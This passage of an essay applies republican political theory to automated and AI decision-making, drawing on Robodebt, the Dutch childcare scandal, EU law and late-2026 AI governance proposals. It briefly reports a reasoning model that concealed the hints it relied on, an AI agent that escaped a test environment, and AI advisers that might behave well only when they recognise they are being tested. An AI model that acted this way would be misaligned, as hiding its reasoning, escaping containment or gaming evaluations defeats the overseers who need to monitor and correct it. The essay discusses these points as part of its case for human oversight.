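Others reply that most people have little influence to lose. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions with what the public wanted. After they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference. Critics pointed out that average and rich Americans agree on most of these questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. That is a poor defence of democracy, since people who get what they want only because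 the powerful also want it depend on the powerful continuing to agree with them.

But surveys and votes capture only explicit influence. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's segregated buses in December 1955, the authorities had kept most of them from voting. Because Black residents made up about three-quarters of the passengers, the bus company lost much of its income for over a year. Money alone did not win the boycott, since the segregation ended only after a Supreme Court ruling. Still, it shows that people whom a political system ignores may have power because someone needs their fares. Poorer and less organised people may rely more on this kind of leverage, so the people with the least influence could lose the most.

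Finally, there may be nothing wrong with giving up influence voluntarily. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and that people who rely on satellite navigation have lost nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. A woman who lets an AI system do her accounts so that she can spend the time with her children is exercising her freedom. She can also take the accounts back later, as long as she or some accountant still knows how to do them.

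Voluntary choices can still add up to a result that nobody chose, as they did on Alexander's lake of fish farms. British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, largely because customers preferred to bank online. Each of those customers made a free and sensible choice. But an 80-year-old man who never wanted to bank online may now have to, because his branch closed when too few people used it. He didn't delegate anything, and he can't reverse the change on his own. If the bank's software later freezes his account by mistake, his freedom will depend on whether he can find someone with the power to unfreeze it.

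## What happened when people contested automated decisions

The Australian government began using computers to reclaim welfare payments in 2015. Members of a tribunal that could overturn official mistakes repeatedly ruled that the resulting debts had no legal basis, but officials kept issuing them until November 2019. Most democracies have such tribunals, which should make a government decision easier to dispute than an automated bank's.

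### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office gave the welfare department only yearly totals. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, a computer compared these totals with the earnings people had reported, and the department asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the department divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings.

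Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Leah, an invented claimant, is out of work from July to December and correctly receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she stops claiming and starts a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, so she has earned A$26,000 by the end of the tax year in June. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole year:

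- assumed earnings: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- assumed cut in benefit: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight
- debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

Leah owes nothing, because she had no wages while she was claiming. Averaging would have given the right answer only if she had earned about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for a later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

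The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. According to APRA's summary of the inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed six-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed.

Mortgage Business reports that the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them.

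Claimants could appeal for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, who had worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that averaging was too weak as evidence and that claimants didn't have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. He said the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. But The New Daily reports that it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. Each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

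The department also kept the rulings secret by not appealing when it lost. The tribunal didn't publish welfare decisions from its lower tier, and The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that the cases would have become public if the department had appealed to the upper one. If Leah had won, a neighbour with an identical debt would have had no way of knowing.

The officials in charge also made little effort to learn from their defeats. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that neither of the two departments involved had any system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or passing important ones to senior staff. The manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year, which is fewer than 33 per person.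 She had also not read the department's 2014 legal advice, which warned that averaging would be unlawful. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had looked into the scheme in 2017, but the inquiry found that officials had misled his office.

The government gave way when it faced a court that would rule in public. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded law service, brought test cases in the Federal Court. The department cancelled the first client's debt, which left the judge little to decide. But the lawyers had a second client, Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had seized. The government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. In November the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded Amato's case. The same month, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action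 for the other victims.

When the government settled that action in 2020, it agreed to refund what it had taken, drop about A$400 million in outstanding demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to RNZ (2025). The compensation came to about A$280 a person. The public inquiry, a royal commission that could compel officials to hand over documents and testify, reported in 2023. The commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Claimants appealed after new evidence convinced them that the first settlement had been unfair, according to a notice from Services Australia (2025).

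In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027. Payments to those who asked for an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

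The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their claims later. From about 2013 the tax office, which ran the benefit, used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and that officials received its scores without reasons. Other families fell under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency.

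The worst harm came from the way officials applied the law. If a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year and the benefit covered €9,000, the parents had to pay the other €1,000. If they had proof of paying only €900 of it, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 back. A parliamentary committee quoted by AP found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation.

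Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The tax office also admitted singling out 11,000 people for extra checks because they had a second nationality.

These parents could go to court, but for years the courts sided with the tax office. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required full repayment and reversed this position only in October 2019. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the committee found judges had played a part, along with ministers, civil servants and parliament. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages with most of the text blacked out.

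The breakthrough began with a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who noticed that many families using her husband's childminding agency had lost their benefits at about the same time. Hundreds of such cases suggested a policy rather than a mistake. In 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that the tax office had treated these families unfairly and should compensate them, but the office was slow to do so. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what the tax office had withheld. The committee reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The government had promised victims at least €30,000 each, according to Dutch News (2021).

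Compensating the right people has proved difficult. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (February 2024) found many parents still waiting for effective compensation, including a couple whose children had not come home. But NL Times (2026) reports that about 20,000 parents may have received money they were not entitled to. Officials had assumed that their own records of letters were incomplete, so they chose to believe parents who said they never got one. This was generous after years of disbelief, but it left the state unable to tell which parents it had wronged.

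### What carries over to AI

Robodebt did arithmetic, and the Dutch model only ranked applications for officials to check, so neither was anything like present-day AI. In both countries, people chose the methods and defended them despite evidence that the methods were wrong. The two scandals are therefore weak evidence about how often a modern AI system would make mistakes. A language model that read Leah's payslips, for example, might well have noticed that she started work in January.

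These cases are better evidence about what happens when a government can accuse people faster than they can defend themselves. Before Robodebt, Australian officials followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme generated about 20,000 letters a week. AI could make accusations even easier to produce. It could also make errors harder to prove. Anyone with a calculator could find the flaw in Leah's debt, but she could hardly find an error in a system that weighed thousands of details about her life.

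### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids organisations to make a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. They may do so if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person get a human involved, give their view and contest the decision.

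The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the article by asking an employee to approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A German woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might have applied to the Dutch tax office, but the article still doesn't cover decisions by an official who really weighs a score against other evidence.

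An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

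Article 22 was unchanged as of December 2026, but it may be rewritten. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had yet to settle its own the next day (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

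The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide on public benefits, credit or jobs. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into practical questions, such as whether a recruiter can adjust a ranking in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. The Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) also lets people ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers only an explanation, so anyone who wants the decision changed has to use other laws.

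Most of this does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the oversight duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards were late. Public authorities that have such a system by then have until August 2030 to comply. The duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also has a new date, according to Digital Policy Alert.

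The delay does not formally cover the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. So Rosa probably can't use it yet to ask her city why it ranked her 4,112th for a flat. She would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### How well people check machines

Both laws rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and psychologists have doubted for decades that people do this well. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 per cent.

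Expertise helps people reject wrong automated advice, but only partly. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

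More recent experiments have found similar problems. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group, and participants went along with this bias up to 90 per cent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected its mistakes less often if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. In one of the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people learned that an AI system was usually, but not always, right and then checked answers online. They became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

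Judges seem more willing to disagree with a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges followed one risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Even that figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without it. In another study it covers, laypeople changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

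Overriding an algorithm can also lead to worse decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

Whether review reduces errors depends on both kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

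*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about benefits and 500 are wrong. If reviewers correct 40 per cent of the wrong decisions but also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, they remove 200 errors and add 285, leaving 85 more than before. Reducing errors becomes harder for reviewers as the system gets more accurate, because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to overturn by mistake.

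Appeals have an advantage over routine checks by officials because people with a wrong decision have more reason to complain, so reviewers see a higher proportion of errors. If half of the 500 wrongly treated people complain and only 5 per cent of the other 9,500 do, reviewers see 250 wrong decisions and 475 right ones. The same reviewers then correct 100 errors and introduce about 14 new ones. Appeals do not help the 250 wrongly treated people who did not complain.

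In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that they could do what the policies required. He worried that such rules would make faulty systems seem acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. He wanted agencies to prove in advance that their oversight worked.

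*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, requiring them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the Act may encourage companies to design systems whose overseers correct too much. That might suit a law meant to reduce risk, but as the bail judges show, it could also produce more mistakes.

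### Why some challenges succeeded

In August 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust the grades teachers had proposed, lowering about 39 per cent of them. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results. The pupils had all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their classmates, so the pattern was immediately obvious. Robodebt letters, by contrast, arrived one at a time, and many recipients assumed they had made a mistake. Some letters went to old addresses, so the people they were meant for first learned of the debt when a debt collector called.

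People who knew about a debt still needed the means to contest it. Officials could have obtained Leah's wage records from her employer more easily than she could have found them herself, but because she had to prove she didn't owe the money, the debt would stand if she gave up. The tribunal was free, but a Federal Court case would have cost far more than a typical debt of A$4,000, so hardly anyone would have brought one alone. Legal aid and the class action solved that problem and also made it harder for the department to end a case by cancelling a single debt.

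A group of teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district, which could dismiss them over scores from a private company's secret software. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. They didn't have to prove that any score was wrong. The district then agreed to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

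Whether outsiders stopped a system also depended on their legal powers and their willingness to question the officials who ran it. The Australian tribunal could cancel a debt but could not stop the scheme, and the Dutch ombudsman could only make recommendations. The Dutch Council of State, an independent court, could have ended the demands for full repayment years earlier, but it accepted the tax office's reading of the law.

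Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that has new powers to escalate important cases. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, the social services department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own interpretation of the law.

### Recourse against prices and disasters

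Nobody can appeal against a fall in wages or a hurricane, but people can sometimes take action against those who made the harm worse. The American engineers whose employers secretly agreed not to recruit from each other won compensation because there were executives to sue. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, residents sued the Army Corps of Engineers over its failed levees and mostly lost, because a 1928 law protects the American government from claims for flood damage. People can also insure against droughts and avoid a high price by going to another shop.

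Leah couldn't switch to another welfare department the way a shopper can switch stores, so she depended more on being able to appeal. But appeals can achieve more against an official decision than against a price or a storm. Once the Australian government admitted that the debts it had claimed were unlawful, it could cancel them and refund the money, whereas no judge can order a drought to end. That remedy existed because the people running the system had to obey a court. If an AI system ran the benefits and nobody could overrule it, Leah would still have no alternative, and nobody could be made to pay her back.

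## Institutions that could keep AI decisions open to challenge

During the Robodebt years, Australians twice re-elected the government that ran the scheme. Those elections were also about taxes, climate change and migration, and hardly any voters knew how the welfare department calculated a debt. Pettit has long argued that elections alone can't give people control over their government. One vote every few years has to cover thousands of decisions, most of which officials make after the election. A majority can also ignore people whose votes it doesn't need.

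Pettit's remedy is a contestatory democracy, in which people can challenge particular decisions as well as choose who makes them. In "Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory" (2000), he compares citizens to authors when they vote and to editors when they object. Competing for votes gives politicians a reason to seek policies that serve widely shared interests. But some of the policies they adopt will serve only a faction or the convenience of officials, and challenges help to remove those.

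A right to challenge a decision is not a right to veto it. If every householder could block a prison, none would ever be built. In *Republicanism*, Pettit asks that governments decide for reasons people can dispute, that people from every group have some way to object, and that their objections be heard by someone who might uphold them. In *On the People's Terms*, he adds that people's control must be "unconditioned", meaning that it must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. A government that could safely ignore its courts but always chose to obey them would fail this requirement.

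His eyeball test applies to people's dealings with each other. Rosa passes it with the director of housing only if he has no power over her place on the list that would give her reason to flatter him. His tough-luck test applies to her dealings with the city as a whole. She can put her rank of 4,112th down to bad luck if she shares control over how the city ranks people and can contest the result. A secret ranking fails this test even if it is perfectly fair, because she has no good reason to believe that bad luck rather than somebody's ill will put her there.

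### Seven conditions for an AI that governs

If an AI system is to govern people without dominating them, Pettit's theory seems to require at least the following.

| Condition | What the city would have to do | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Tell applicants that an AI system ranks them, and publish its rules | People assume they made a mistake and never complain |
| Reasons people can check | Show Rosa which facts lowered her rank | She can complain but can't find the error |
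| Standing for anyone affected | Hear tenants' groups and people missing from the list, as well as applicants | Errors survive if the victims are poor or unaware of them |
| A forum the AI does not control | Send appeals to a tribunal with its own staff, budget and software | The system judges its own case |
| Power to suspend and reverse | Let the tribunal freeze an allocation, undo it and stop the method for everyone | Rosa wins, and the next family suffers the same error |
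| A working alternative | Keep people and records that could allocate flats without the system | Nobody dares to suspend it |
| Periodic renewal | End the system's authority after a few years unless the council votes to extend it | A trial becomes permanent through neglect |

A weakness at several stages of an appeal can add up. Suppose the system wrongly ranks 1,000 families. They have to learn of the decision, understand it well enough to dispute it, get a hearing, persuade the tribunal and see the city carry out the ruling. If four in five of the families who reach each stage get past it, the number who end up with a remedy is

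1,000 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 328.

Perfecting one stage would raise the number only to about 410, while a complete failure at any stage would reduce it to zero.

An AI system can produce a plausible explanation for almost any decision, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may explain their decisions more accurately, but a tribunal doesn't have to rely on their explanations. It can rerun Rosa's application with a different postcode. If she jumps to 900th, the postcode mattered, whatever the official explanation.

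The timing of a suspension also matters. In Germany, an objection to an official order normally suspends the order until someone rules on the objection, with exceptions such as tax demands. Under a similar rule, Leah would have kept her money while she disputed her debt, and the delay would have burdened the welfare department more than her.

The working alternative may be the easiest condition to lose, because keeping it looks wasteful until somebody needs it. In October 2006, Dutch campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with the country's voting machines. The Netherlands was able to return to paper ballots within two years because local officials still knew how to count by hand. A city that had dismissed its housing staff ten years earlier would have to keep using a faulty system while it trained replacements.

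There is an old republican model for renewal. In 1689 the English Parliament made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without its consent, and then gave it for about a year at a time. If Parliament did nothing, the legal basis for military discipline lapsed. Britain still has to renew its armed forces legislation every five years. The renewal is now a formality, which shows how a check can weaken, but the burden is still on those who want the power to continue.

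### Delegation to central banks, courts and regulators

Democracies already hand many decisions to people whom voters did not choose. In "Depoliticizing Democracy" (2004), Pettit approves of some of these arrangements, such as having commissions draw constituency boundaries, since politicians would draw them to suit themselves. Someone might therefore say that a governing AI would be just another expert body.

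The Bank of England shows how such a body can stay under control. The Treasury can take over monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used this power in the first 25 years after Parliament created it in 1998. Republicans can still count it as a protection, because they already hold that a threatening power matters even when no one uses it.

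The European Central Bank is much harder to overrule, because EU treaties guarantee its independence and member states can amend them only unanimously. In August 2011, days before the bank began buying Italian government bonds in large amounts, its president and the governor of Italy's central bank wrote privately to the Italian prime minister to ask for pension reform, privatisation and a review of the rules on dismissing workers. Italians learned the details only when a newspaper published the letter. Critics thought the bank was using its power over interest rates to make policy that belonged to parliament. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only where they can set a clear goal and monitor progress, and should keep major choices about who gains and who loses. By that standard, a city might let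 an AI system schedule repairs, but not decide whether families or disabled people should get flats first.

A court's ruling on a statute is easier to reverse than its ruling on a constitution. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had complained too late about years of unequal pay. Congress changed the law less than two years later. But when the court struck down the federal income tax as unconstitutional in 1895, opponents of the ruling needed a constitutional amendment, which took until 1913. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that judges who can strike down laws settle moral disagreements by a vote among themselves, although citizens have an equal claim to settle them. His objection would apply at least as strongly to an AI with the same power.

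A legislature can abolish a regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American air fares, closed in 1985 under a law passed by Congress. Dependence on expertise is harder to end. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. Passengers were safer because there was more than one regulator, and airlines could use other planes.

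Courts and central banks depend on other people to carry out their decisions. Alexander Hamilton reassured Americans in 1788 that judges would have "neither force nor will", since they could not pay soldiers or seize the treasury. If a central banker refused to leave office, the staff would soon stop taking instructions, and other economists could do the job. Delegating decisions to AI could be similarly safe if the AI did not also control the police, the budget and the choice of its successor, but a handover would probably give it control of all three.

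### Alexander's five forms of handover

Parekh lists the five forms of handover in Alexander's "Against Against Handover" on a scale that begins with human control today: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo quotes the instruction that defines the God form. The other four names allude to familiar political arrangements, but Alexander's versions may differ in detail, so judgments about those arrangements apply only provisionally to his proposals.

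Kemalism is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president, who used a one-party state to impose a new alphabet, a secular legal system and many other reforms. Voters first removed his party from power in 1950, twelve years after his death. The army, which saw itself as the guardian of his principles, then forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. A Kemalist AI might therefore be a ruler that reforms a country and then gives power back, or a guardian that lets people govern until they break its principles. In the first case, renewal is the crucial condition, since an AI that decides when people are ready to govern themselves may never think they are. In the second, people would have elections and courts for most purposes, but no forum could overrule the guardian when it stepped in.

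"President Claude" suggests having an AI hold an existing office. This could meet all seven conditions if humans kept the other constitutional powers. Voters could refuse it a second term, judges could strike down its orders, and the vice-president could take over. But Claude's developer could change the president's character with an update, so the public would also need control over updates. The arrangement would become much more dangerous if AI systems also replaced the generals and judges.

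In a Parliament of Angels, many AI systems would presumably rule together and check each other. A republican thinks that even an angel has a master's power if nobody can remove it, and so rejects James Madison's 1788 claim that government would need no controls if angels governed men. Having many angels helps only if they can really disagree. If each of five independent members had a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw in a bill, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they were copies of one model and made the same mistakes, it would be 1 in 5. Even a parliament of AIs that debated perfectly would need to answer to people outside it.

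A night-watchman state does little beyond protecting people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI limited to this role would leave schools, taxes and housing to elected governments, so it would control far fewer decisions than the others. It could also publish its reasons after each intervention. A way to suspend it would be harder to arrange. If the AI's job is to stop people from building a dangerous weapon, a switch that any government could use would be useless, since the government building the weapon would use it. Requiring several rival governments to agree might work, provided that the AI could not resist them. Someone would also have to decide whether a strike that closes a port counts as violence.

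In the form called God, people ask an aligned AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, and they can check it only before they appoint it. The AI might still explain its decisions and listen to complaints, but no forum could overrule it and its mandate would never expire. Zhou is right to reject this form even if the AI is benevolent. The scale from human control to God also hides how much it matters whether people can remove whoever holds power. A watchman nobody can dismiss could threaten freedom more than a president who has far wider duties but faces an election in four years.

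### The proposals of late 2026

OpenAI's "People must remain in control of the future", published on 30 November under the names of Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for keeping AI within limits that people set. Its first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning and a critic of OpenAI. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

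To tell when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests a measure called perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word, or piece of a word, that really comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

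perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose the model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity has the advantage that an outsider could check it on a text the developer hasn't seen. But it is a poor guide to how capable AI is relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, yet those models posed no danger of ruling anyone. Perplexity also doesn't depend on whether a model is answering homework questions or running a police force. A limit on it might keep models simple enough for people to oversee, but wouldn't give people a forum for challenging decisions or a way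 to appeal them.

According to Constantin, the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to one that didn't. So for now OpenAI can enforce the limits only on itself. It says it did something like this in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A threshold could become a real limit if legislatures adopted it, so Downes seems too harsh in concluding that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. But OpenAI has left the hardest part to others before. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, but that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

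Ball starts from power rather than capability. In his November essay, he asks how people can keep control of their institutions, having set out principles for doing so in August. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, shares the worry of Kulveit and his colleagues that AI could free rulers from needing soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. He borrows Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees that nobody has the power to uphold. He wants a balance in which no person, company or small group can "dominate the rest", which is very close to the republican ideal. He doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions would not be free either.

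Ball's most specific proposal is that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders' bodies or property, someone must be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. The two aims can be compatible, as they are with car number plates. Anyone can note the plate of a car that hits them, but in most countries only the authorities can freely look up its owner. Traceability would give Rosa somebody to complain to, but it would help her less if a landlord's system, a bank's and the city's each made a small and defensible contribution to her troubles. Legislatures and courts would have to enforce the rule, since Ball cannot impose it even on his own employer.

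Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside the companies. These assessors may see problems that the public can't, but they can only report them, and they influence a company mainly by embarrassing it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a public agency that can fine a bank or close it. Even legal powers may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. A government would also need its own information. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how much of the companies' work AI now does.

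These proposals mostly protect the public by keeping AI controllable, but none would yet give an ordinary person standing to challenge an AI's decision about her.

### Objections to contestability

A tribunal may not be able to judge what it doesn't understand. One reply is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them in an afternoon. People can also judge a dispute between experts without being experts. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), people who answered questions about stories they couldn't read were right 60 per cent of the time unaided and 88 per cent after two AI models had argued for opposing answers.

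Each question in that experiment had a correct answer, though, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story. A tribunal deciding whether an AI's economic plan will leave people better off in thirty years would have nothing similar to check. It could insist on smaller steps whose results show within a year or two, though this would be somewhat less efficient. If a plan can't be broken up, and only a superintelligence can tell whether it is sound, I don't think this objection has an answer. People could still reject the plan, but they would have to do so without knowing whether it was sound.

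People might ask other AI systems to explain the decision. They would then depend on those systems, but that dependence need not be domination. A defendant depends heavily on a lawyer but can dismiss her, hire another or complain to the body that licenses her. AI advisers would be similarly safe if people could choose between several that were made by different companies and had nothing to gain from the decision under review.

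Those advisers might not be independent, however. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025). In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Second opinions may therefore become less useful as models improve. People can reduce the risk by keeping some human experts and testing advisers on cases with known answers, but advisers that can recognise the tests could behave well only during them.

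When automated decisions are too fast for people to review as they happen, people can still set limits in advance and correct mistakes afterwards. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent, much of it in minutes, as automated traders sold to each other. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No human could have followed the trades as they happened, but people had written the rule that triggered the pause and had kept the power to cancel trades. Similarly, an AI system that allocated benefits could start with a few hundred claimants and stop automatically if refusals doubled.

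Some actions can't be undone. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. People can contest the rules for when such a system may fire, but only beforehand, and stricter rules may make the defence slower or less effective. If an enemy's weapons leave no time for any human decision, people must choose between letting the system decide when to fire and risking the attack.

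Companies or countries that keep humans in charge may also lose to rivals that don't. They can try to make defection unprofitable. On Alexander's lake, an owner gains $299 a month by switching off the filter. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, a penalty of *P* removes the advantage when

*q* × *P* > 299.

With a one-in-two chance of detection, any fine above $598 would be enough. International rules can work similarly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country joined. A bloc of large economies could refuse to buy from AI companies that no independent body can inspect.

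But the world had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals, and no country expected to rule the others by continuing to make them. A government that believed putting AI in command would win it a war might accept any trade penalty, and it could hide a data centre more easily than a factory's exports. The reply is therefore convincing for banks and housing departments but weak for armies. If one great power refused to take part, the others would have to either give up human control or fall behind.

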